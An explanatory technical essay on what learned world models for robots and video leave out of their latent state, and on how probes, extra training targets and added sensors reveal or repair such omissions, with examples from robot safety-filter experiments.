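# What Learned World Models Leave Out, and How Omissions Can Be Found

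## What is the state of a learned world model, and why does it come with no list?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. A robot can use one to predict the result of a movement before making it, and a developer can watch a generated video of a car's next few seconds without putting a car on the road. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds. The paper defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, made under the limits of finite computing power. Every world model therefore leaves something out, and it is hard to find out what.

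In a simulator that engineers wrote by hand, anyone can look up what the state contains. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach used in control theory, where a person first selects the variables x that describe the system. An update rule, dx/dt = f(x, u), gives the rate at which x changes under a control input u. A second equation, y = g(x), turns x into what the sensors would register; in a simulator with pictures, a renderer does this. Video games work similarly. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a game engine that stores the fact that a door is locked and keeps it while the player is elsewhere.

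Someone who reads the code of such a simulator can go through its list of variables and notice that wind is missing. A reader who has never thought about wind may well miss the gap, but there is still a finite list that two people can examine and argue about.

A learned world model comes with no list of what it represents. Its developers train a neural network on recordings until its predictions of later observations are close to the real ones. An observation is what the sensors record at one moment, such as a camera frame. The state is the set of quantities that, together with the actions, determine what happens next or the probability of each outcome. The network usually receives only observations, which it summarises in internal numbers called its latent state. Nobody chose or labelled what these numbers represent.

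### A ball on a line

A single observation can leave out part of a system's state. For example, a ball rolls along a line at one unit per second, and a camera photographs it once a second. One photograph shows the ball at position 2. The next will show it at 3 if the ball is rolling right, or at 1 if it is rolling left. The ball's state consists of its position and velocity, but the photograph shows only its position.

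Now suppose that half the balls in the training data roll right to 3 and half roll left to 1, and that a model must predict a single next position, m, from one photograph. Its average squared error is ½(3 − m)² + ½(1 − m)² = 1 + (m − 2)². The best guess is therefore 2, with an error of 1, while a guess of 3 or 1 has an average error of 2. Training thus rewards the model for predicting a next position that never occurs. If nine balls in ten roll right, the best guess is 2.8, which is still not the next position of any ball.

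Some models sample one possible future at random instead of predicting an average. Such a model would show the ball at 3 half the time and at 1 the other half. Each picture looks right, even though the model lacks the velocity needed to determine which one is correct.

A second photograph solves the problem. If the ball was at 1 and is now at 2, the rule "twice the current position minus the previous one" gives 3 as the next position. This calculation uses the velocity without storing it as a separate quantity. A trained network can similarly use a variable that has no entry to look up. Wang and colleagues note that a single observation does not reveal velocity, acceleration or the continued existence of an object that has gone out of sight. World models infer these from past observations. Some update a latent state with each new observation, others use a fixed window of recent frames, and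 large video generators treat the whole sequence of past frames as their state.

The ball example also illustrates four terms used in the search for omissions. A rollout is a sequence of predictions in which the model uses each prediction to make the next. The model that receives one photograph predicts positions 2, 2, 2 while the real ball moves to 3, 4 and 5, so the gap widens at every step. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a named quantity, here the velocity, from a latent state. An intervention is a deliberate change to a latent state or an input to test whether the prediction changes as it should. For example, reversing the velocity should make the predicted ball turn round. Coverage is how densely the training data sample the situations and actions that arise when people use the model. If every ball in the recordings rolled slowly, a fast ball is outside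 the training data's coverage.

An omission is a variable, object, rule or possible outcome that matters to the question asked but that the model does not represent or use. For example, a ball's colour does not count as an omission if the question is where the ball will go.

### Three families of model

The oldest of the three main families learns a latent state with the help of reconstruction or reward. DreamerV3 compresses camera images into a latent state, steps it forward under each action, and learns by reconstructing the image and predicting the reward, a number that scores how well an agent is doing its task. TD-MPC2 learns by predicting its own next latent state, the reward and the sum of future rewards, without reconstructing the image. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) classes the Dreamer and TD-MPC lines as task-specific because they need reward signals or privileged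 access to the state. A reward gives developers some control over what the latent state holds, because representing anything that affects the reward helps the model predict it, but it doesn't give them a list of what else the state holds.

Models in the second family predict their own embeddings, the vectors of numbers that encode their inputs. They include Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learned from video by predicting the embeddings of hidden patches, and LeWorldModel, or LeWM, a small model that Maes and colleagues trained from raw pixels and actions, without rewards. LeWM's encoder summarizes each frame in 192 numbers and builds a single vector from them. A predictor takes the recent vectors and actions and predicts the next vector. Training reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the vector that the encoder produces from the real next frame. This objective alone would allow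 collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same vector, so the prediction is always perfect but the model omits the entire world. LeWM avoids collapse with a second term in its objective, which pushes the embeddings to spread out like an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud that extends equally in every direction.

The round cloud also explains why there is no list. If all the embeddings are rotated together and the predictor is adjusted to match, every number in every vector changes, but the distances between vectors and the prediction error stay the same. The second term also stays the same, because rotating a round cloud doesn't change its shape. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to keep velocity, or anything else, in its own slot. Two equally good models could hold the same information even if no single number had the same meaning in both.

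This family is developing quickly. In *LeWAM* (2026), Fu, Siebert and colleagues trained one such model both to predict and to choose actions. It raised the success rate from 28.6% with earlier models of the kind to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. Despite these gains in control, the latent state still has no named parts. Researchers also disagree about whether models should leave out image reconstruction. Yann LeCun, who proposed the approach, holds that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but values reconstruction as a way to trace what a compressed representation has failed to preserve. The team's position seems stronger for finding omissions, because a blurred or missing cup in a reconstructed image is at least a clue that a person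 could not get from looking at a vector.

Video world models, the third family, generate the predicted frames themselves. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that take in and produce language, images, video, audio and actions. Given some frames and a series of actions, they can generate the video that should follow. A separate network, which NVIDIA kept frozen during training, first compresses the video by a factor of 4 in time and 32 in both height and width. The model then produces new compressed frames by removing noise from them step by step. The format of the actions is documented. For a robot, it contains the change in the pose of the head camera and of the hand, and how far the gripper is open, so a reader can tell that grip force is not an input. This format is the closest thing such a model has to a list of what is in its state, but it covers only the inputs.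 No document records which parts of the input the network uses or what it works out from them.

Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in October 2026, generates scenes that a user can walk through and change by typing. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor Genie 3, and that Google calls it early and experimental. According to Popular AI, Google says that objects may not persist and visual details may drift in long sessions, during navigation or after complicated edits, and that complex interactions and spatial accuracy remain open problems. Google also shortened the demonstration sequences, so they are poor evidence of how the model behaves in a long session. Genie 3 had some of the same difficulties. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* lists its limits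 as imperfect accuracy about real places, trouble with several independent agents in one scene, and recall of particular interactions for up to a minute.

### Four kinds of omission

A world model's omissions fall roughly into four kinds. The model may lack a variable, as the single-photograph model lacks velocity. It may have the variables but lack a rule for how they change, or have a wrong one, as when it represents the ball's position and speed but predicts that the ball will pass through a wall. It may lack an object or a possible outcome, such as a second ball further along the line or the chance that the ball will burst. It may also invent content, such as a ball that appears in the prediction where there was none. Invented content is a form of hallucination, a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. It belongs with the omissions because the model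 has failed to retain some fact that would have ruled the invention out.

Viewers of Google's launch footage for Genie 4 found possible examples of several of these, which Popular AI collected. A second castle appeared in a dragon sequence as the camera moved. A castle tower changed from square to round within about eleven seconds. A motorcyclist gained a helmet, although Google's published prompt asked for a rider without one. These observations come from an internet forum, not a controlled audit. They do not show that Genie 4 lacks an internal map of its scenes, because nobody has publicly described its internal representation in enough detail to tell.

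They do show that sorting is harder than the four headings suggest. The changing tower might mean that the model never stored the tower's shape, or that it stored the shape but not the rule that masonry keeps its shape. Both would look the same on screen. The kinds also occur together. *Popular AI* mentions a crowded railway platform in the same footage. If a passenger walks behind a pillar and a different but equally plausible one comes out, the model has lost one person and invented another, and a casual viewer won't notice.

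The people who examine a model may or may not have thought of any of these kinds of gap. A known unknown is a gap that someone can name and therefore test for. For example, they can test whether the model keeps track of velocity, or of whether the door is locked. An unknown unknown is a gap that nobody has thought to ask about, so no test for it exists. An expert may be able to name a gap that a novice would never think of. Training data won't reliably reveal the unknown unknowns, because, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out, safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed dataset. A fault missing from the data is hard for the model to learn, and it is also hard for examiners to think of, because the data is where they would most naturally look for ideas.

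### Approving a plan by rollout

This matters more when a world model's rollouts decide what a robot does, as in LeWM, than when they only make films. LeWM's planner starts from the current camera frame and a picture of the goal, and tries many sequences of actions in the model. It scores each sequence only by the distance between the final predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal picture, and keeps the sequences with the smallest distances. Suppose a glass stands between the robot's arm and the cube it has to move. Breaking the glass worsens a plan's score only if the encoder represents the glass and the predictor predicts that it will break. Otherwise, a plan that breaks the glass gets the same score as a plan that encounters no glass.

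A harm that the model omits looks the same in a rollout as no harm. Suppose 10 of 100 plans would do damage, and the model represents the damage in 7 of them. A reviewer who watches the rollouts rejects those 7 but can't tell which 3 of the remaining 93 are harmful. A planner that searches for the most efficient plan may be more likely to choose a harmful one than a reviewer who picks among the 93 at random, because a route through glass that the model doesn't represent is often shorter than the route around it.

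Frequent checking helps to a degree. Maes and colleagues have the robot carry out only the first few planned actions and then plan again from a new camera frame, because prediction errors accumulate over a long rollout. This lets the robot correct mistakes that are visible in the new frame, but it cannot save a glass that broke during those first actions. It also doesn't help with damage that the camera cannot capture or the encoder leaves out.

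*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a prominent 2024 safety proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, calls for a verifier to check an AI system's plans against a world model and a formal statement of what counts as safe. Such a check can rule out only harms that the world model can represent.

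## Why does a learned model leave something out?

Suppose a world model predicts that a cracked ball will bounce off a wall, but the ball bursts. The same wrong prediction could have any of three causes, each with a different fix. If the crack is inside the ball, where the camera cannot see it, an extra sensor helps. If the crack is visible but so thin that representing it hardly lowers the loss (the error score that training reduces), a new training target helps. If the recordings contain almost no cracked balls, new recordings that include them help.

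In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) first defines what a model would need to keep, then asks whether training could reveal it, whether the trained model stored it, and which source of information the model took it from.

### Task closure: what the model needs to keep

Whether a variable counts as missing depends on the question, so the same model can have an omission for one user and none for another. Vakalis defines the task closure as the smallest set of coordinates (numbers such as a position or a velocity) that can answer a chosen family of questions, up to a chosen number of steps ahead, over a chosen range of states and actions. If the question is where a ball will be in three seconds, the closure contains its position and velocity. If the question is also whether the ball will survive hitting the wall, the closure includes the crack in the ball, unless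 the horizon ends before the ball reaches the wall.

The closure can include more than the picture shows. In Vakalis's example of a sine wave, one reading doesn't show which way the signal is moving, just as one photograph doesn't show which way the ball is moving. So a model can reproduce every observation accurately and still lack part of what it needs.

The closure also depends on which states and actions the analyst chooses to consider. If the analyst considers only those in the training recordings, and no recording shows a cracked ball, then the crack is not in the closure and a model that ignores it counts as complete. A good score against such a closure is no evidence of how well the model handles situations outside the recordings.

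### Reachability: could training reveal the variable?

A variable is reachable if the information available in training can identify it. Vakalis describes four routes. A single frame can show an object's colour. Memory can preserve an instruction that appeared once. A series of frames can reveal friction, which no single frame shows. The developers can also supply the variable as something to predict, such as a reward or a label. The model can store only what these four routes together can identify, so longer training won't add a variable that they don't reveal.

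*Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that variables such as mass and internal temperature are permanently invisible to models that predict pixels. Its proposition, "Pixel-Space Causal Blindness", concerns two different states, z and z′, that a function g turns into the same picture, so that g(z) = g(z′). The model receives the same input in both cases and must make the same prediction. If the true futures look different, that prediction is wrong for at least one of them. The proposition makes the stronger claim that the model can predict neither future correctly, which the proof doesn't show.

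The argument is valid for a model that sees one frame, such as the single photograph of the ball. But *CLAP* (2026) notes that video world models often receive a history of frames. For such a model, the proof must replace g(z) with the sequence of pictures that a state produces under a given series of actions. It then applies only to states whose pictures match throughout the sequence, a much stricter condition.

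Measuring drag from an object's motion takes three frames. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PokeWorld, a simulator in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A gliding object slows down according to |v(t)| = |v(0)|e^(−γt), where γ is the drag coefficient. Three frames give two successive displacements, and their ratio is e^(−γΔt), where Δt is the time between frames. If an object moves 10 pixels and then 8, γ is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 per frame. If it moves 10 and then 9.5, γ is about 0.05. The first two frames can be the same for both objects, so the difference in drag may show only in the third.

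Tan and colleagues trained a small network to estimate drag from 16 steps of gliding, and it recovered the coefficient almost exactly from the frames alone. They gave this network the true drag values during training, so the result shows that the frames contain the information, but not that a world model will extract it unaided. *IMPULSE* (2026) cites some evidence that models can do so, from earlier work in which the features of video models, including V-JEPA 2, encoded friction and elasticity when the motion was in view.

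Some properties cannot be inferred even from a long history. In PokeWorld an object's mass has no effect on how fast it slows down, so no number of gliding frames reveals it, although a push can. Collisions identify only the ratio of two masses, a fact used by *PhysMind* (2026), a system that fits physical models to video. If two balls on a line change velocity from u₁ and u₂ to v₁ and v₂, conservation of momentum gives m₁/m₂ = (v₂ − u₂)/(u₁ − v₁), so doubling both masses leaves the video unchanged. If no chain of collisions connects two objects, their masses cannot be compared at all. The hidden crack cannot be detected before the impact either, because every earlier frame is the same with or without it, so a model can at best give the probability of a burst.

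Dobrin and Chmiel also point out that if a state contains more numbers than a picture has pixels, some states must share a picture under any linear rendering. This is seldom the reason for an omission. A PokeWorld frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, while the state needs only eleven numbers: the positions and velocities of the finger and object, plus the object's mass, drag and stiffness. Mass is invisible in a frame because it doesn't change how the object looks.

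The two authors work at ARYA Labs, and their paper proposes an alternative that applies known physical laws to named variables. Its guarantees assume that the right laws are available and that the variables already have values, since naming a variable such as temperature doesn't supply its value.

### Admission: did the model store it?

Vakalis counts a variable as admitted if a simple probe can read it from the frozen latent state, on new data, with a score above a preset threshold. The score is R-squared, the share of the variable's variation that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A score below the threshold doesn't prove that the information is absent.

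A model can leave out a variable even when its inputs carry information about it, and Tan and colleagues explain why. Squared error rewards predicting the average outcome, so knowing a variable lowers the loss only if it changes that average. In PokeWorld, an object's stiffness barely changes how it moves but strongly affects the peak force on the finger. Stiffness could not be recovered from a model that received the finger's touch readings but had to predict only future embeddings (R-squared of −0.01). The R-squared rose to 0.43 for a model that saw only images but had to predict both embeddings and touch, and to 0.50 for one that also received touch readings. When the researchers removed the moments of contact from the touch part of the loss, stiffness again could not be recovered.

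The same team found a more striking case in recordings of real robots. In an untrained network that received images, the gripper's pose and force readings, a probe could read the current force with an R-squared of 0.91, because the measurement passed through the network. R-squared was −0.16 after training on visual targets alone, but 0.88 when training included force as a target. Installing a force sensor is therefore not enough, because training can make its readings inaccessible to a probe.

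How far ahead a model must predict also affects what it leaves out. Velocity makes little difference to the next frame but a large one sixteen frames later. In one PokeWorld comparison, training to predict one step ahead gave an R-squared of 0.30 for velocity, while training to predict 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead gave 0.64. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) reports a similar pattern for energy in a simulated wave. A probe recovered the wave's energy with an R-squared of 0.13 from a network trained to predict the next state, and 0.99 from one trained on a target that depended on energy.

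#### The arithmetic of a small object

A loss that weights all pixels equally gives little weight to a small object. An object that fills 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 frame covers 256 of 50,176 pixels, which is 1/196 of the frame, or about 0.5%. If the object differs from its background by a brightness d and the model erases it, the mean squared error rises by d²/196. Making the whole frame too dark by d/14 adds the same amount, because (d/14)² = d²/196.

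A network with spare capacity can still learn to draw the object despite its 0.5% share, because doing so lowers the loss. Compression makes this harder. Cosmos 3's compressor, which shrinks height and width by a factor of 32, would turn such a frame into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the object would cover a quarter of one cell. *TOGBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated aerial images, describes the resulting errors, in which tiny objects come out malformed, the wrong size or missing even when the scene around them looks realistic. Its remedy gives more weight in the loss to the places where the objects are, so it works only for objects that somebody has already marked.

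*IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of physical understanding, reports a possible case in video. A Cosmos model's reconstruction of its input lost a ball after a few frames, although the ball was still visible in the original. The authors speculate that the compressor dropped the ball because of its size, but they had also cut the frame rate sharply to fit the model's input.

Large, busy backgrounds cause the reverse problem. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) put a new natural image behind a simulated robot at every step, and DreamerV3's average score over six tasks fell from 777 to 397. Their version, which reconstructs only the regions that a learned filter selects, scored 490 with these backgrounds. Without them, it averaged 708 to DreamerV3's 777, and on one running task it scored 474 to DreamerV3's 724. These figures suggest that the filter sometimes removes something useful, although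 the paper describes the two models as matched on plain scenes.

#### A variable worth a third of one percent

Vakalis directly measured how little a variable can contribute to the loss, using a synthetic environment in which each value of one signal partly repeats the previous value. A coefficient sets the strength of this repetition and is fixed within an episode but differs between episodes. It cannot be determined from a single frame, but a simple regression on products of successive frames recovered it with an R-squared of 0.81, so the frames clearly contained enough information to estimate it.

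The models in this test learned to predict the next token, a discrete code for part of the observation. Knowing the coefficient would have reduced the loss on its own signal by 0.041 to 0.045 nats. Averaged over the seven fields of the observation, that is about 0.006 out of a total loss of roughly 1.8, or 0.32–0.35%. A probe could not find the coefficient in any of the five trained models. Vakalis then added an output that had to predict the coefficient, without changing the architecture, data or training time. In one run the score rose to 0.78. In another, the model only memorised the training episodes until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight.

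So lack of capacity did not cause the omission. The analysis is exploratory and covers one artificial environment, so 0.3% is not a general threshold below which models leave variables out. But it shows that a model can have a nearly optimal loss and still lack a variable, so total loss is a poor guide to omissions.

#### Supervision rank

Developers can add targets to make a model store more, but extra targets help only if they are independent. Vakalis calls the number of independent targets the supervision rank. Let L be the vector of closure coordinates and Σ its covariance matrix, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The columns of a matrix U define the mixtures of coordinates that the model must predict, Y = UᵀL. In this linear setting, the supervision rank is

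r_sup = rank(Cov(Y)) = rank(UᵀΣU).

Suppose a position p and a velocity v are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The targets p + v and 2p + 2v give a matrix UᵀΣU with rows (2, 4) and (4, 8). Its determinant is 16 − 16 = 0 and its rank is 1, because the second target is twice the first. The targets p + v and p − v give rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the rank is 2 and the two targets together determine both position and velocity.

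Vakalis tested the idea in a model built in the style of DreamerV3. The environment turned four known coordinates into an image that also contained a much more variable distracting pattern. A linear readout recovered the coordinates from the image with an R-squared of about 0.85. From the model's latent state, the R-squared for all four coordinates was only 0.10 when the model had to predict one fixed mixture of them as its reward, but 0.765 when it had to predict all four.

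Those two versions also differed in how they encoded the target, so Vakalis next varied only the number of independent targets. With one to four targets, the model learned to store one coordinate per target. Giving a single target more weight still led it to store only one coordinate, and shuffling the targets between examples led it to store none. Averaged over three runs, the pattern also held for the part of the network that predicts future reward.

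Suppose a planner scores each plan with a single reward, progress minus damage. A plan with progress of 5 and damage of 4 has the same reward as a plan with progress of 1 and no damage, so a model that stores only the reward cannot distinguish them. Training the model to predict damage separately could help, but giving the reward more weight in the loss would not.

The formula counts linear mixtures, so it can miss ways in which a nonlinear reward depends on several coordinates. Supervision rank also governs only what the model doesn't learn by other routes, such as reconstruction. In another of Vakalis's environments, where every frame plainly showed all four coordinates, the model learned to store them from reconstruction alone, and the reward added nothing.

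### What models discard when they do not reconstruct images

If reconstruction uses capacity on irrelevant pixels, dropping it seems natural. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) did this in small experiments and substantially outperformed Dreamer when the scenes contained distractors or natural video backgrounds. But without reconstruction, the model may discard something that a later user needs. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), an embedding model keeps the information needed to predict another embedding and discards what it cannot predict in that embedding.

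In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) demonstrated both risks with observations of 102 numbers each. Two formed a signal that changed predictably with the actions, and the other 100 were new random noise at every step. Training an encoder to reconstruct the observations did not favour the signal, because every number varied by about the same amount. Even with a latent state of 100 numbers, this encoder kept the signal poorly. An encoder trained only to make the future predictable kept the signal with about a hundredth of the error, but lost nearly everything else. Training on both objectives preserved the signal and almost all the detail.

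Whether a detail in a scene is noise that a model can safely leave out depends on the task. Scardecchia and Yang collect reports of details that decoders could not recover from models trained without reconstruction, including background texture, the arrangement of foreground objects against a static background, and, in long rollouts of LeWM, the orientation of a robot's hand. A planner may not need the hand's orientation to push cubes, but it does need it to pour water.

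Embedding models don't reliably discard the background either. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) points out that a static or slowly changing background is very easy to predict, so a model can easily achieve a low prediction loss by encoding it. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) tested LeWM on two versions of a cube task that differed only in whether the background varied between episodes. When it varied, the embeddings grouped mainly by background. Quite different positions of the robot and cube had similar embeddings, and planning was significantly worse. LeWM's second training term spreads the embeddings out, but it doesn't specify what should distinguish them.

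In *Underwater C3-JEPA*, a study of an underwater salvage robot, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM and their own model on the same simulated recordings and control signals. They then froze both models and trained identical probes on each to read three quantities that matter for gripping a sunken object.

| Average probe error | LeWM | C3-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the gripper's joints | 9.81° | 4.90° |
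| Relative position of the target | 0.79 m | 0.60 m |
| Heading of the target | 13.82° | 6.50° |

Yang and colleagues conclude that LeWM's objective discards much of the visual information that manipulation requires, but the comparison with C3-JEPA doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. C3-JEPA also starts from DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, and learns from masks that mark the target and the gripper. A separate test suggests that the masks matter a great deal. Without them, the same architecture reconstructed image features slightly better, but the parts of its latent state no longer corresponded to the target and gripper. The safest reading is that C3-JEPA kept more about the gripper and target because its developers had singled them out.

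*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) found that probes could not reliably read all of a robot's physical state from individual embeddings until the researchers made that state a training target. In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe embedding models that preserve rich visual information but lose the physical consequences of actions. To counter this, they add the executed action as an extra training signal. Both fixes address gaps that the researchers had already identified.

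### Assignment: where does the model get the variable?

A model can often get the same variable by two routes. A robot might learn how slippery a floor is from its shine or from the way its wheels skid. If it learns only from the shine, it will misjudge a dull but oily floor, even when its wheels skid. A test on shiny floors would not reveal this omission. Vakalis calls the question of which route supplies a variable its "assignment", and answers it by replacing the information on one route at a time and checking whether a probe can still read the variable.

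One might expect a model to use the route whose removal would increase the training loss most. Vakalis tested this with a variable that the model could get either directly from a frame or indirectly from a series of actions and responses (the temporal route). Removing the frame route increased the loss more in one setting, while removing the temporal route increased it more in the other. Before training, Vakalis recorded a prediction that the model would switch routes between the two settings.

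The model took the variable from the frame in every run, even where the measurements favoured the temporal route by about 51 standard errors. The temporal route worked well once the frame route was removed, and a probe then read the variable with an R-squared of 0.90. Nobody knows yet why the model used the frame route, and the experiment covers only one artificial system. The result is still a clear counterexample to the idea that developers can infer which sources a model uses from their contributions to the loss.

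Chance also affects what a model leaves out. Vakalis trained twenty models near the point where the temporal route begins to work, all with the same architecture, data and schedule. Nine of them stored the variable well enough to pass the threshold, though none had after a quarter of the training time. An omission found in one model may therefore be absent from another trained the same way, so a developer who retrains a model has to test it again.

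### When the data hardly contain the variable

The loss is an average over the recordings, so a rare event contributes little to it, just as a small object does. If an event occurs in one clip in 10,000 and the model's error on it is 50 times the usual error, the event accounts for only about 0.5% of the loss. Collisions in driving recordings are a likely example. If the event also occupies a small part of the frame, its share of the loss is even smaller, because the fraction of clips is multiplied by the fraction of the frame.

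A model can also leave out a variable that the sensors can record if its effects rarely appear in the data. In PokeWorld, drag shows up when an object glides, but the steps around a contact contain little gliding. From those steps, Tan and colleagues' estimator recovered drag with an R-squared of only 0.41, even when it was also given touch and the finger's own motion. Many hours of video from a robot that never lets go of what it pushes would contain almost no information about drag. Recording a few releases would add much more information than recording more hours of the same behaviour.

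The formula for supervision rank includes this effect. If every ball in the recordings rolls at the same speed, the variance of v is zero. The targets p + v and p − v then vary only with position, so the rank falls from 2 to 1 even though the developers specified two targets.

It is hard to say how much data is enough. In one of Vakalis's environments, a model still learned a hidden parameter from 40 distinct episodes. With 20 or fewer, three training runs were too few to tell whether the model had learned the parameter or memorised the episodes. Developers can give rare examples more weight, but when there are only a handful, this increases the risk of memorisation. If the data contains no examples of an event, developers must collect or simulate some, which requires them to think of the event first.

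## How can a quantity that the sensors never recorded be noticed?

A colour camera does not record temperature, so a world model trained on its pictures can learn only how heat changes the way things look. The most direct way to notice such a gap is to add a sensor that records the missing quantity, then compare models trained with and without its data. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this for two kitchen tasks in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*.

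Observations can leave two kinds of gap. In an estimation gap, the observation does not reveal whether the situation is already dangerous. For example, wax in a pan can be too hot yet look much as it did a minute earlier. In a prediction gap, the observation reveals a failure once it has happened, but not that it is about to happen. For example, a camera can show rice on a table, but not whether an opaque bottle contains any.

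### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In both experiments a safety filter checked the actions that the robot's ordinary controller proposed, and replaced them with a fallback when it predicted a failure. Kim and colleagues trained the wax filter entirely on rollouts of the world model. A classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. From this the filter learns a value V(z), the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from then on. Leaving out some refinements,

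V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. The fallback takes over when the value drops to a preset threshold. Both the alarm and the choice of fallback therefore depend on what the latent state represents.

The robot held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and its ordinary controller kept the pan there. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. A person steered the robot through the 180 training runs, which were recorded by a colour camera and an infrared camera. The team counted a moment as a failure if the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The filter whose world model received both kinds of image lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter that had only colour images failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals for the two lift rates (80–100%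 with both kinds of image and 4–39% with colour only) are far apart.

A simulation shows how a filter can go wrong in this way. A vehicle starts cool and at rest on a hot plate. If it burns, the colour image shows this only after it drives off. The filter with infrared images accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time. The colour-only filter kept the vehicle on the plate, because without infrared images this harmful action looked like the safe one. Under the formula, driving off can lead to an image of a burnt vehicle, which has a negative margin, while staying never does.

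In an experiment on the prediction gap, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Half of the 650 training runs used an empty bottle. One world model received camera images and readings from a touch sensor. The other had the same architecture but received zeros in place of the touch readings, so the comparison isolates the information from touch. The robot then tilted a filled bottle 50 times. For more than half of the action sequences that caused spills, the camera-only model had predicted that a spill was unlikely.

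The usual summary scores barely showed this. On 16-step rollouts, the two models had F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.991. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, with a maximum of 1. The reported proportions imply that the models disagreed on only about 1% of the samples. When they did disagree, the camera-only model was wrong about 75% of the time. Most moments in a recording are probably easy to classify, because the bottle is upright or the rice is already on the table, and these moments largely determine the scores.

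### How much a picture reveals about danger

Kim and colleagues also propose a measurement that needs no robot trials. Let Y be the safety label (safe or unsafe) and X the observation. If a fraction p of cases is unsafe, the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at X is its entropy,

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The mutual information is the amount by which the observation reduces this uncertainty:

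I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Dividing it by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1.

Nobody knows H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the picture. The team therefore trains a linear probe on the model's frozen image encoder to give a probability Q that the situation is unsafe. The probe's cross-entropy, H(P,Q), is its average penalty on new data, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. It equals H(Y|X) plus a term that measures how far Q is from the true probabilities P. That term is never negative, so

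I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − H(P,Q).

By the Barber–Agakov lower bound, a poor probe can make a picture seem less informative than it is, but not more informative, apart from sampling error.

Accuracy can be misleading here. If 10% of cases are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.469 bits. A classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time but removes none of this uncertainty. Suppose the wax looks slightly glossy in half the cases, 20% of the glossy cases are unsafe, and all the others are safe. Knowing whether the wax is glossy lowers the uncertainty by 23%, to 0.361 bits. But the best accuracy is still 90%, because "safe" is the more likely answer whether or not the wax is glossy.

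The measured share for the wax was 0.221 with colour images, 0.801 with infrared and 0.853 with both. The gap between colour and infrared looks much smaller in terms of accuracy, which was 87% with colour and 97% with infrared. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, so a classifier that always answers "safe" scores 0.5. With colour images, balanced accuracy was only 0.626.

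The labels came from the infrared images, so infrared was bound to do well, and its score is best read as a reference for what this kind of probe can achieve. Only four of the 40 held-out runs served as the final test. The measurement concerns the present label, so it tests for estimation gaps. Spilled rice is clearly visible to the camera, so finding the prediction gap required comparing rollouts with what later happened.

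### Two remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use the extra sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared. Using this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their PokeWorld experiments when they used touch as a training target.

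Training cannot add temperature to a colour image, however, and the third model's encoder still removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty. The model seems to have become better at predicting what actions do. Lifting a pan off a hot plate reduces the risk of overheating whatever the present temperature, so the model can learn this without being able to read the temperature. The filter's timing suffered because the model lacked that reading. With infrared input, the filter stepped in at an average brightness of 0.695 (standard deviation 0.073), close to the failure limit of 0.75. The third model's filter stepped in at an average of 0.522 (standard deviation 0.208). It would keep wax from burning but would often lift it off the heat too soon.

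The other remedy is to make the filter more cautious without changing the model. For the rice task, the team looked at the action sequences that had caused the 50 recorded spills and noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted for each. They wanted at most 12% of such sequences to get past the filter. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from past errors, then puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities. This was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so with the camera-only model the robot had to stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%.

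Both filters then let through a spill in 14% of 50 trials with a filled bottle, close to the target. The camera-only filter was more often too cautious with an empty bottle, which is always safe to tilt. It allowed the pouring motion in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch. The method's guarantee holds only if new trials resemble the calibration trials, so it doesn't cover a smoother grain or a wider bottle neck. A required threshold as low as 0.02 also suggests that the model lacks something that matters for spills, although it doesn't identify what.

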